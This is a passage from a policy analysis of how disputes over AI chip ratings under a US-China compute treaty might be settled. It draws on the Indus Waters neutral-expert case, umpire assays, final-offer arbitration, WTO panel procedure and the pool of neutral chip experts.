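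If Lino finishes in July 2027 as planned, the case will have taken more than ten and a half years from India's request. Even the 21 months Lafitte needed would be too long for a chip treaty, because a site with 31 unlocked units of Chip X could complete a forbidden training run in about 15 months.

A chip expert should be much faster, because a laboratory can test a chip in days and no river has to be modeled. Suppose the treaty allows two weeks to prepare the joint statement and appoint an expert from a list approved in advance, 30 days for testing, and a month for comments and the final decision. In those two and a half months, the same site could finish about a sixth of a forbidden run.

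In his timetable, Lino planned to circulate a draft decision, take written comments and meet the governments to discuss it before making it final. Anyone whose decisions are final ought to give both sides this chance to find mistakes. A chip expert could do the same in two weeks.

Lino also refused Pakistan's request to decide parts of the Ratle design early and leave pondage for later. Pakistan had asked because construction was moving quickly, but Lino replied that the parts depended on one another and that he risked overlooking something if he took them separately. The questions about Chip X are easier to separate. An expert could rule on whether the lock is secure before finishing the speed tests, and if the lock is secure, there might be little left to dispute.

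India's withdrawal suggests that a good procedure may not keep a technical dispute separate from politics. India left while it was ahead, because of a wider conflict with Pakistan unrelated to spillways. A Chinese or American government could also abandon a chip case for unrelated reasons. The expert can still issue a decision, which other states can use to judge who is complying, but neither the expert nor the appointing authority can make a government reduce the number of chips at a site.

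### Technical or legal?

Pakistan mainly argued to Lino that he should answer only technical questions and that the points India had raised were legal ones. To judge the pondage, it said, he would have to choose a method of calculation, which meant interpreting definitions elsewhere in the treaty. Pakistan also argued that his answers would affect many other Indian plants and that he would have to decide what earlier rulings meant.

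Lino accepted much of the description but not the conclusion. He pointed out that the word "technical" does not appear in the list of questions for the expert, and that the commissioners who interpret the treaty first are usually engineers themselves. The design rules refer to what is "sound", "economical" and "customary", words that nobody can apply without interpreting them. If every question of meaning had to go to the court, the expert would have hardly any questions left to decide. Lino therefore concluded that he could interpret other parts of the treaty if a listed question required it. But he had no general power to interpret the treaty, and his decision would apply only to Kishenganga and Ratle.

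The same argument would arise over Chip X. The chip's uncapped speed is a technical question, while the choice between rating it as sold and at its fastest is a legal one. Suppose the treaty lets an expert decide "whether a declared rating conforms to the formula". On Lino's reasoning, the expert would have to choose between the two readings to answer, and could rate Chip X at either 8,000 or 12,800 TPP. If the list instead contained "the highest speed the chip can sustain", the expert would report that speed and have no reason to say which reading is correct. The wording of the list therefore determines who interprets the formula, though its drafters may not notice this.

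Governments will probably call a dispute technical or legal depending on which label suits them. Lino observed that in 2009 Pakistan had described nearly identical questions about Kishenganga as technical and suitable for an expert. It later preferred a ruling that would apply to all of India's planned dams. In the Chip X case, the challenging party would call its complaint technical if it expected an engineer to focus on what the hardware can do. The declaring party might call the same complaint legal because it expected lawyers to read the formula more strictly, or to gain time.

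But Pakistan had a sensible point. When a question of method affects every new dam, answering it one dam at a time is wasteful, and two experts could answer it differently. Under a chip treaty, if one expert rated Chip X at its full speed and another rated a rival's chip at its capped speed, there would be two rules for firmware caps. If expert decisions set no precedent, as under the Indus treaty, neither rule would displace the other.

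The obvious remedy is for a tribunal to state the rule once and for experts to apply it. The parallel Indus court has tried roughly this for pondage. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India must base its calculation on a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection of how a plant will operate, and may not invent an operating pattern that inflates the pondage.

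Such a rule narrows the dispute but still leaves an engineer much to judge. A tribunal might similarly hold that a chip should be rated at the fastest speed its users could realistically reach. The expert would then have to decide whether users could realistically remove the cap with an afternoon's work on specialist equipment, or with a stolen signing key. The expert would have less discretion if the parties agreed in advance on limits for the attempt to remove the cap. No wording will perfectly separate legal questions from engineering ones, so the treaty should also name one body to decide, within a few days, which kind a question is.

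### Umpire assay

Some disputes are only about a number. For example, the governments may agree that Chip X counts at its unlocked speed but disagree about how high that speed is. The expert could measure it, but the metals trade has a way to resolve many such disagreements without calling anyone in.

When a mine sells ore concentrate to a smelter, the price depends on how much metal the concentrate contains. The two companies take samples from the same lot and seal some in reserve. Each has its own samples tested, and they exchange results at the same time so neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's. If the results differ by less than an agreed margin, the companies use the average. Otherwise, they send a reserve sample to an independent laboratory, called the umpire.

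Contracts differ on how to use the umpire's result. Under one common version, the middle of the three results becomes final. Under another, when the umpire's result lies between the other two, the companies average it with whichever of their own results is closer. The company whose result was further from the umpire's usually pays for the umpire's test.

Suppose the declaring party's laboratory measures Chip X at 600 TFLOP/s and the challenger's measures it at 700. If the agreed margin is 20, the gap exceeds it and a sealed spare chip goes to the umpire. If the umpire measures 670, the rating is based on 670 under the first version and on 685, the average of 670 and 700, under the second. The declaring party pays under both versions, because its figure was 70 away from the umpire's and the challenger's was only 30 away.

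The two versions treat exaggeration differently. If the challenger had reported 900, the middle figure would still have been 670, and the challenger would only have had to pay the umpire's fee. Under the averaging version, the declaring party's 600 would have been closer to the umpire's figure, and the result would have fallen from 685 to 635. The averaging version therefore gives governments a better reason to report what they measured, since the fee alone would hardly deter them.

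The method suits chips fairly well because the testers would already be keeping sealed spares. But like any speed test, it can't establish a chip's peak speed, and the umpire should still run both sides' code.

### Final-offer arbitration

In final-offer arbitration, each party submits one number and the decision-maker must choose one of them. Major League Baseball has used this method for decades to settle players' salaries, and Canada and the United States agreed to use it for some tax disputes between their governments. An expert can apply it as easily as an arbitrator can.

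Requiring the decision-maker to choose the offer closer to their own private estimate discourages extreme claims, because an extreme offer is likely to lose. If the decision-maker tends to split the difference instead, each side gains by asking for more.

How far apart will the offers be? Suppose neither government knows exactly what the expert will conclude, but both expect the estimate to follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The declaring party offers a low rating *a* and the challenger a high rating *b*. The expert picks *a* if the estimate falls below the midpoint, *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2. Write F(*m*) for the probability of that and f(*m*) for the height of the bell curve at *m*. Then:

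Expected rating = *a* × F(*m*) + *b* × [1 − F(*m*)]

The declaring party chooses *a* to make this as low as possible, and the challenger chooses *b* to make it as high as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to each offer to zero gives two conditions:

F(*m*) = ½ × (*b* − *a*) × f(*m*)

1 − F(*m*) = ½ × (*b* − *a*) × f(*m*)

The right-hand sides are the same, so F(*m*) must equal one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the mean, μ, and each government has an even chance of winning. Adding the two conditions gives (*b* − *a*) × f(μ) = 1. A normal curve has height 1/(σ√(2π)) at its mean, so:

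*b* − *a* = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.51σ

If σ is 0.05 H100-equivalents, the two offers would be about 0.125 apart. With a mean of 0.70, the declaring party would offer about 0.637, which would allow 25 chips at an unmonitored site, and the challenger would offer about 0.763, which would allow 20. The original claims about Chip X, 0.506 and 0.809, were 0.303 apart.

Neither government would gain by changing its offer. If the challenger raised its offer by 0.01, for example, it would gain 0.01 in the half of cases it wins, or 0.005 on average. But the midpoint between the offers would rise by 0.005, cutting its chance of winning by about four percentage points. Losing leaves it 0.125 worse off than winning, so the lower chance of winning would cancel the 0.005 gain.

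Better testing rules would make the expert more predictable, which would bring the offers closer together. Halving σ would halve the gap. A government that especially fears losing would make a more moderate offer than calculated here. The calculation assumes that both governments expect the same thing of the expert. If each is confident that the expert will agree with it, the offers could be much further apart.

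Final-offer arbitration is less accurate than letting the expert announce an estimate. If the true rating is 0.70 and the governments offer 0.637 and 0.763, the expert must choose one of the two, and either is wrong by about 0.063. The expert's own estimate would be off by only 0.04 on average. The argument for final offers is that the governments, seeing that their numbers are about 0.125 apart and that each side has an even chance of losing, may settle on 0.70 themselves.

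### Why neither method can choose a rule

Both methods fail when the dispute is about what the treaty means. Suppose the two laboratories agree that Chip X runs at 500 TFLOP/s with its cap and 800 without it, but one government reports the first figure and the other reports the second. The umpire can reproduce both figures, so the case is settled by whether it removes the cap before the test. A laboratory technician choosing a firmware setting would then be interpreting the treaty.

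Final offers work even less well, because the expert's possible conclusions no longer form a bell curve. The expert will conclude either 500 or 800, depending on the reading, so the parties are no longer under pressure to moderate their offers. If the declaring party offers 500, the challenger could ask for 1,000, a speed nobody thinks the chip can reach. An expert who believed the right answer was 800 would have to choose 1,000, which is 200 away, over 500, which is 300 away. The declaring party could likewise ask for less than 500.

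Even if the expert chose a sensible offer, the same dispute would arise over the next capped chip, because the expert would have picked a number without adopting a rule. The treaty could instead have the expert determine both speeds, using either method for each if necessary, and leave the choice between the speeds to a body that can interpret the formula and give its reasons.

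## Arbitration on the model of WTO panels

An arbitration panel could make that choice. The usual model is a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements. The Indus court of arbitration is a similar tribunal, but the WTO has far more experience to learn from, with hundreds of complaints brought by its members since 1995. Those complaints concern tariffs, subsidies and import bans, so applying the procedure to chips is an analogy.

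### From complaint to retaliation

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a government that objects to another's conduct first requests consultations. The other government has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin confidential talks. If the talks haven't settled the matter within 60 days of the request, or 20 in urgent cases, the complainant can ask for a panel.

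A request for a panel goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, in which every WTO member has a seat. The other government can block the request once. At the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to reject it, a rule called negative consensus. On November 24, 2026, for example, the United States objected to a panel on its additional duties on Brazilian goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil only has to repeat its request to get the panel.

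A panel normally has three members. The WTO's staff propose names, which the two governments should oppose only for "compelling reasons". If the governments can't agree within 20 days, either one can ask the Director-General to choose. This happens often, and the Director-General appointed about 70 percent of panels between 1995 and mid-2020. Citizens of the disputing states, or of states that join the case as third parties, can't serve unless both governments agree.

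The complainant then files its arguments and the other government answers. The panel questions both at a closed meeting, receives written rebuttals and holds another meeting. It sends the two governments a draft summary of the facts and arguments, followed by an interim report with its conclusions. They can ask it to reconsider particular points. The WTO's suggested calendar for these steps totals 23 to 34 weeks. The calendar includes no time for expert advice or laboratory tests.

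The Dispute Settlement Body must adopt the panel's report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. Before 1995, adoption required consensus, so the losing government could block a report by objecting. Under the current rule, known as negative consensus, it can block a report only if every other member, including the winner, agrees. Three members of the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats, hear each appeal. They can review the panel's legal reasoning but not its findings of fact.

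A panel recommends that a government bring its measure into line with the agreement, but it can't change the government's law or tariff. If the government can't comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time", which an arbitrator sets if the parties can't agree. If it still doesn't comply, the complainant may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the harm it has suffered. Negative consensus applies to that request too.

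Members rarely keep to this timetable:

| Stage | Time limit | Average, 1995 to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | 5.4 months |
| Panel | 9 months | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | 90 days at most | 4.3 months |
| Time to comply, if an arbitrator sets it | 15 months (guideline) | 11.5 months |
| Panel on whether the loser has complied | 90 days | 13.2 months |

Adding the averages gives only a rough total, because they come from different sets of cases, but it suggests that a complainant waits about 27 months for a final ruling and more than three years until the other side has to comply. One case about US duties on washing machines took over four years, including 779 days at the panel stage (Cato Institute, 2019).

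Understaffing causes some of the delay. *Busier than ever* (2018) reports that six panels formed between December 2014 and December 2015 told the parties they would start late because the WTO didn't have enough experienced lawyers to assist them. Governments that sign a chip treaty could avoid that problem by spending more on staff. Shortening the exchange of arguments would be harder, because governments want time to prepare their cases and a panel that rushes them risks an appeal.

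### Experts in the hormones dispute

WTO panelists are mostly trade officials and lawyers, so they need help with technical questions. They may consult individual specialists or set up an expert review group, whose report is "advisory only". In both cases the panel remains responsible for deciding the facts.

In a dispute over hormones in beef, the choice of experts helped undo a ruling. The European Communities, the EU's predecessor, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States complained in 1996 and won in 1998. When the ban stayed in place, the WTO authorized American retaliation worth $116.8 million a year. In 2003 the Europeans adopted a revised ban, which they said rested on new scientific studies. In November 2004 they complained that the United States and Canada were still retaliating.

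The new panel asked international bodies on food standards and cancer research to suggest experts, let the governments nominate and comment on candidates, and chose six scientists. It asked them in writing whether hormone residues in meat could cause cancer, whether the European studies had examined that risk, and whether evidence since the first case had changed what was known. The scientists answered in writing, the governments commented on the answers, and everyone met for a hearing in September 2006, 19 months after the panel was set up. The panel did not publish its report until March 2008.

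The Europeans had objected to two of the six experts, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had worked for the international committee that found the hormones safe, and the European studies criticized that committee's work. The panel consulted them anyway. In October 2008 the Appellate Body held that this had compromised the panel's impartiality, and partly for that reason it reversed the findings against the ban. It could not decide from the record whether the ban was lawful, and it recommended another proceeding. The governments settled in 2009 with a deal on imports of hormone-free beef.

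An engineer who had helped write the TPP formula, or had tested Chip X for either government before the dispute, would be open to the same objection. A chip treaty should therefore require governments to raise objections to experts before testing starts, and have someone outside the panel rule on them within days. Replacing an expert at that point is much less disruptive than discarding the results later.

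The Appellate Body also held that a panel should not replace a government's scientific assessment with its own, but should ask whether respectable science and coherent reasoning support the assessment. This standard suits food bans, since governments may tolerate different levels of risk. In a dispute over a chip's rating, it would favor the declaring party, because a panel could find both 500 and 800 TFLOP/s defensible and leave the declared figure in place. A chip treaty would therefore have to instruct the panel to determine the correct figure itself.

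### How the appeals stopped

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. Negative consensus protects the creation of panels, the adoption of reports and the approval of retaliation, but appointing appeal judges takes ordinary consensus. The United States blocked every appointment, which left only one judge when an appeal needs three. That judge's term ended in 2020, and members still haven't agreed on replacements, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

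*The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025) lists American complaints about the Appellate Body, including that it often missed its 90-day limit. Panels overran their own limits by much more. The more serious complaint is that the judges invented rights and obligations that members had never accepted. The United States counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019.

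The vacancies let a losing government block almost any ruling by appealing it. The Dispute Settlement Body can't adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and no one can decide the appeal while the Appellate Body has no members. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", and Kawase calls the practice "rampant" in *The MPIA & the Rule of Law under Geopolitical Tensions*.

The two sides can also agree to leave a ruling unadopted. In April 2023 a panel ruled for Taiwan in a case about India's tariffs on technology products. At the request of both governments, the Dispute Settlement Body put off considering the report eight times, then postponed it again until October 27, 2026, Third World Network reported. Taiwan may be using the unadopted report as leverage. The delay does little harm when a tariff affects mainly two traders, but with a chip rating, every other member of the treaty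 would be relying on a number that a panel had already found wrong.

The Appellate Body seems unlikely to be restored soon. At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams 2026) calls dispute settlement a "footnote" at the WTO's ministerial conference in March, and *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Sumana and Van den Bossche 2025) predicts that the Appellate Body will remain inoperative for years. Members have, however, begun to discuss making panel reports final.

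### The arrangement that China joined

In 2020 a group of members, including China and the European Union, created a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It rests on an existing clause that lets WTO members send a dispute to arbitration if they promise to accept the award. Participants promise not to appeal into the void against one another (Pauwelyn 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*). Appeals go instead to three arbitrators, who should decide within 90 days. The award binds the parties without a vote by the membership, so the loser cannot block it.

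Cambodia's accession in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Participants maintain a pool of ten arbitrators and select three at random for each appeal. The United States has not joined, but China was among the governments that restated their commitment to the arrangement in the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026).

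China has also lost a case under the arrangement. The European Union complained in February 2022 that Chinese courts were ordering patent owners not to sue in other countries. According to a commentary on JD Supra, members set up the panel in January 2023, its report is dated April 2025, and the arbitrators issued their award on July 21, 2025. *In new twist, WTO overturns panel ruling in EU-China IP dispute* (Kanth, 2025) reports that the arbitrators reversed parts of the panel's ruling and upheld several of the European claims. The arrangement solved the problem of blocked appeals but not of slow panels, since the appeal took about three months and the panel more than two years.

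In *The MPIA as Sub-Optimal Solution to Restore WTO Dispute Settlement*, Pauwelyn calls the arrangement the best option likely to be available for the foreseeable future. That seems right for trade among its participants. The main lesson for a chip treaty is that governments should agree to accept the award before they know who has won. A two-country treaty would also need a rule for vacancies. Judges could stay in office until someone replaces them, or a panel's report could become final automatically if the appeal body can't sit.

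### China's complaint about chip controls

China filed a WTO complaint against American chip export controls in December 2022, two months after BIS issued its first sweeping rules. Its commerce ministry called legal action a "necessary way to address our concerns" (Inquirer, *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*). The United States agreed to let Taiwan join the consultations because Taiwan had earned 26 percent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021 (Taipei Times, 2023). In its letter accepting Taiwan's request, the US trade representative's office (USTR) reserved its position that WTO procedures are not a place to resolve national security questions.

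China has apparently never asked for a panel, so the case would still be in consultations after almost four years. When the Commerce Department tightened the controls again in November 2026, China's foreign ministry condemned "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese interests. But Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) mentioned no new step at the WTO.

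The US position relies on a clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action concerns nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States argues that the government invoking the clause alone decides whether it applies, but panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel considering Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It still gave Russia wide discretion over how to respond and ruled in Russia's favor.

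Three days before China filed the chip complaint, panels rejected the American security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum in cases brought by China and three other members. The United States appealed the following month, which blocked the rulings because the WTO's Appellate Body cannot hear appeals. China could expect the same response if it won a ruling on chips, so it has little reason to spend two years obtaining one. The complaint still puts China's objections on record, and China can revive the case if the appeals system recovers.

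If drafters copied the WTO's security clause into a compute treaty, the exception would cover the whole agreement. Every chip limit is a security measure, so a government that disliked a rating could declare the subject beyond review. Drafters could leave the clause out for ratings, but a companion provision would be harder to give up. It allows a member to withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. For Chip X, that might include the firmware keys and the design of the arithmetic units, which the panel would need to see.

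### Chip X before a panel

Suppose a compute treaty copies the WTO procedure but omits the security clause, and the challenging party files a complaint about Chip X. The declaring party spends two months defending the 500 TFLOP/s figure in consultations, then blocks the first request for a panel but can't block the second. The governments reject each other's candidates, so the head of the treaty organization appoints three panelists who are neither American nor Chinese.

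The panel asks independent engineers to test the chip with specified tools. Suppose they remove the cap and calculate a peak of 800. A neutral expert might have to stop at that finding, but the panel can also decide what the formula means.

Under the general rules of treaty interpretation, the panel would consider the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. The declaring party would argue that a chip's speed ordinarily means how fast it runs as sold. The challenging party would argue that the treaty exists to prevent large unmonitored training runs, which depend on what a chip's owner can make it do. The panel might hold that a cap lowers a rating only if a technician with the specified tools can't remove it. Chip X would then be rated at 12,800 TPP, and an unmonitored site could hold 19 of them instead of 31.

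A dispute on the WTO model would take about 14 months, including an appeal, if everyone met the ordinary deadlines. By then, a site with 31 unlocked chips would be about a month short of completing a forbidden training run. At the WTO's average pace of 27 months, it would have finished one run and be three quarters of the way through another. A WTO ruling also usually requires the loser only to change its conduct, not to make up for harm done during the case, and in this case nobody could undo the training.

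The ruling would be more useful for the next capped chip. WTO reports formally bind only the parties to the dispute, but panels usually follow earlier reasoning, so a chip maker could read the Chip X report and design its lock to pass the same test. The United States objects to this practice, among other things. The Appellate Body expected panels to follow its interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to, which American officials regarded as lawmaking by judges. A chip treaty could let the two governments jointly replace an interpretation for future chips, much as WTO members can for their own agreements.

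### Adapting the model to chips

The automatic start would be easy to copy for chip disputes, and it would fix the main weakness of the joint commission, where the declaring party can veto even a test. It may also help governments settle. About half of recent WTO complaints end in consultations, and a government probably negotiates more seriously when it knows that a panel will follow. Automatic panels should also discourage unilateral penalties, since WTO members may not decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules. But this prohibition depends on governments respecting it, and the Brazilian case arose from duties that the United States imposed after its own investigations.

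Negative consensus would work even better between two governments than among the WTO's 166 members. A ruling would stand unless both governments agreed to reject it, and the winner would agree only in exchange for something it preferred to the ruling. The rule would have to cover every step, including appointments and the budget, because a government can block the process at any step that still requires ordinary consensus.

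The WTO's usual pace would be too slow for chips, but a rating dispute could move faster. In urgent cases a WTO panel should aim to report within three months, and the interim arrangement shows that arbitrators can decide an appeal in about the same time. A rating case also involves one product and one formula, whereas a trade case may involve dozens of claims. With 20 days for consultations, a month to choose panelists and three months for the panel, Chip X would have a ruling in about five months if nobody could appeal. That is still twice as long as the expert procedure suggested earlier, but the panel would interpret the treaty as well as settle the chip's rating.

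WTO-style retaliation would work poorly for disputes over AI chips. WTO arbitrators match retaliatory tariffs to lost trade, and when the parties disagree about the amount, they tend to choose a figure between the two claims. Nobody can calculate how much trade one side loses when the other has 12 extra unmonitored chips. The challenging party could instead suspend an equivalent obligation, for example by leaving some of its own sites undeclared, but then both sides would have unmonitored computing power.

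A chip panel would need retaliation less often than a WTO panel, because the treaty could let it set the rating itself without waiting for a government to change a law. Penalties would matter only if the declaring party refused to apply the new rating to its own data centers. In that case, a halt to chip sales would be a more fitting response than a tariff on unrelated goods.

Defenders can point to the WTO's experience with commercial secrets. In the cases about subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, WTO panels let approved people read the most sensitive business data only on isolated computers in secure rooms. Similar rules could protect a chip maker's design files. But the Airbus panel took almost five years, and the secrets it protected were prices and sales forecasts, with no military use. A government can also refuse to hand over information. WTO panels may treat such a refusal as evidence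 against it, and a chip panel could do the same.

The United States and China have accepted panels in the past, and by mid-2020 they had brought 39 WTO disputes against each other. The United States objects mostly to a standing court that built up its own case law, so a temporary panel without an appeal stage would avoid some of that objection. But the United States also maintains that no outside tribunal may review its security decisions. It would have to give up that position for chip ratings before it could sign a treaty with binding panels.

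## Finding neutral experts when US and Chinese firms employ most of them

To test Chip X, an arbitration panel, a neutral expert or a secretariat's laboratory would draw on the same small group of independent engineers, who know AI chips well enough to challenge a maker's claims but don't depend on American or Chinese chip companies for their careers.

### Where the expertise is

Counts of chip architects by country are hard to find, but sales give a rough idea of where they work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates how many chips the largest designers sell each quarter and converts them to H100-equivalents. Its estimates for the first nine months of 2025 add up to these shares:

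| Designer | Country | Share of computing capacity sold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 62% |
| Google | United States | 19% |
| Amazon | United States | 10% |
| AMD | United States | 5% |
| Huawei | China | 4% |

The real American share is a little below the table's 96 percent because the table leaves out every Chinese designer except Huawei. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, about half of them from Huawei, according to data from the market research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. If the other cards were as powerful as Huawei's, China's share would be about 8 percent.

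The Chinese numbers are also the least certain. Nvidia publishes its revenue and has disclosed some chip totals, but for Huawei, Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on volume estimates from outside analysts. Epoch AI has no stake in the answer, but it still had to work from other people's specifications. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that the conversion to H100-equivalents uses peak 8-bit speeds "on paper". The data imply a rating of about 0.34 for Huawei's Ascend 910B, within the engineering papers' range of 0.28 to 0.38.

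Nvidia's share of accelerator shipments in China fell from 55 percent in 2025 to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon had between 3 and 7 percent each. An engineer at Cambricon may be independent of Huawei, but the US government would hardly accept the engineer as independent of the Chinese government.

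Experience of running chips at scale is similarly lopsided. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Everyone else, including other American companies, owned less than a quarter.

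Chip engineers are more geographically spread out than their employers. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, began in Israel, Nvidia has large design teams in Israel and India, and AMD has one near Toronto. The parties to a treaty could therefore find plenty of chip architects who are citizens of third countries, but many of them would work for American companies and hold American shares.

### Designing a chip and measuring one

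Measuring a chip takes different skills from designing one, which makes the shortage less severe than the sales figures suggest.

A laboratory needs performance engineers to find the speed Chip X sustains. They write fast programs for a particular chip and can tell why a program runs slower than it should, but they don't need to know how to lay out a circuit. Public supercomputing centers employ many of them. A center usually tests a new machine against the vendor's promises before accepting it, which is similar to checking a declared rating. For sampling and measurement error, the laboratory could hire metrologists, who specialize in measurement and need to know little about AI.

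Trying to remove the speed cap is a job for security researchers, and outsiders have defeated a similar cap before. In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that cut its speed by about half when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The next month Nvidia accidentally published a driver that lifted the restriction. In May 2022 NiceHash, a Slovenian cryptocurrency mining company, released software that restored full speed on most of the capped cards without Nvidia's help. That was 15 months after the first capped card went on sale, far longer than a treaty test could last. Universities have such expertise too. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria, for example, helped discover Meltdown, a flaw in most Intel processors of the time.

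The theoretical peak is harder to establish. It takes a chip architect to count arithmetic units from a design or from images of the silicon, and most people who have designed a large AI accelerator learned how at a handful of companies. In the Chip X example, a performance engineer could confirm the measured speed of 616 TFLOP/s, but the parties would need an architect to defend the theoretical peak of 800. The parties would therefore have many more experts to choose from if the treaty rated chips by measured speed.

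### Candidates from other countries

The companies that manufacture chips know them intimately, but they also have the strongest commercial ties.

| Group | What its specialists could judge | Main ties |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Chip layouts, variation between chips | North American customers provide about three quarters of its revenue; US rules limit what it can make for China |
| Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) | Memory | They supply Nvidia and need US permission to equip their factories in China |
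| ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Manufacturing, but not computing speed | They sell heavily to China, within limits set by their own governments and Washington |
| Smaller chip designers | Theoretical peaks | They compete with the companies they would judge |
| Public supercomputing centers | Sustained speed, power, software | Most of their experience is with Nvidia or AMD chips |

TSMC's engineers could probably count the arithmetic units in an American chip faster than anyone outside the company that designed it. TSMC makes Google's AI chips, for instance, on orders from Broadcom, the American company that handles their physical design. But TSMC's business depends on keeping its customers' secrets, so it would be reluctant to lend staff to a tribunal that might rule against a customer.

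Smaller chip designers would have fewer such conflicts, but larger companies tend to absorb them. The Japanese group SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, bought Britain's Graphcore in 2024. AMD hired a team of engineers from Untether AI, a Toronto chip company, in 2025, according to AIMultiple. South Korea still has Rebellions and FuriosaAI, and Japan has Preferred Networks. Their architects have the right skills, but a finding against Chip X might help their companies' sales.

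I think the supercomputing centers are the best source of neutral testers, because they are public bodies that already check vendors' claims. Their weakness is that each tends to know one kind of chip best. Germany's largest machine, JUPITER, and Switzerland's, Alps, both run on Nvidia chips, Finland's LUMI uses AMD's, and Japan's RIKEN institute has chosen Nvidia as a partner for its next system. Researchers in general are also used to Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from a venture capital firm, counts mentions of chips in research papers and finds that Nvidia's rivals have made little headway, although papers naming AMD chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year. An engineer who has spent a decade tuning code for Nvidia may unintentionally get less performance out of a Chinese chip and so rate it too low.

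Beijing would also notice that Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands are all US allies. Switzerland and Singapore look easier for both governments to accept, since each has strong universities and working relations with Washington and Beijing. Even there, the treaty would have to require checks on individual experts' ties to companies, because Huawei has a research laboratory in Zurich and Nvidia works with universities almost everywhere.

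### Who can get hold of Chinese chips

Nvidia sells its chips in much of the world, so specialists in dozens of countries have used them. Far fewer people outside China have worked with an Ascend chip. Air Street Press counted 213 papers mentioning the Ascend 910 in 2026, up from 137 the year before, and many of their authors presumably work in China.

The staff of TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, may be the best qualified people outside the US and China to judge a Chinese chip. The company found TSMC silicon inside Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2024, and a year later it identified foreign components in the newer 910C. In October 2025 China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, which barred Chinese organizations from cooperating with it. Beijing would reject its staff as neutral experts before any others.

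American rules also discourage foreign laboratories from gaining experience with Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because their makers had probably used American technology without a license. The guidance made an exception for anyone who obtains such a chip solely to find out what it can do. A laboratory in Singapore could therefore test an individual chip, but it would risk breaking the law by running a cluster of them for ordinary research, which is how engineers become good at using a chip.

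A foreign engineer could rent Chinese chips through a cloud service to learn the software and run speed tests remotely. But the cloud company would control the firmware, clocks and cooling, so the tests would measure only the chip's speed under that company's settings. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN, the software that programs its chips, which should make it easier for outsiders to write fast code for them.

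### Evidence of national bias

Researchers have examined the votes of judges at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, but there seems to be no comparable study of engineers in treaty disputes. The court has 15 judges, no two from the same country. A state with no judge of its nationality on the court can appoint one for its case.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2004), in *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, examined 56 cases in which the judges voted on substantive questions. Judges with no relationship to a party voted for it about half the time. When a judge's home state was a party, the judge voted for it 85 to 90 percent of the time.

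Posner and de Figueiredo also found that judges favored states about as wealthy as their own and states with similar political systems. Bias could therefore still affect the other 13 judges' votes, even if the two national judges cancelled each other out. They found only weak evidence that regional or military alliances mattered. The published version, *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), still described the finding on wealth as strong but called the one on political systems weaker.

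Other scholars have read such figures more generously. Il Ro Suh found in 1969 that judges had backed their own governments in 82 percent of cases, but did not conclude that national judges were incompatible with international justice. In 1987, Edith Brown Weiss found a high degree of consensus and no lasting voting blocs that had significantly affected decisions. Posner and de Figueiredo reply that the earlier studies did not control statistically for other factors. *"Judicial Nationalism" in International Law* objects that governments and academics had assumed, with little questioning, that judges sympathize with their compatriots.

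The votes don't show why judges side with their own governments. A judge may feel loyal, may have learned to read treaties the way the government's lawyers do, or may have been appointed because the government already liked the judge's views. Someone choosing chip experts has to worry about all three, because each makes an expert's answer predictable.

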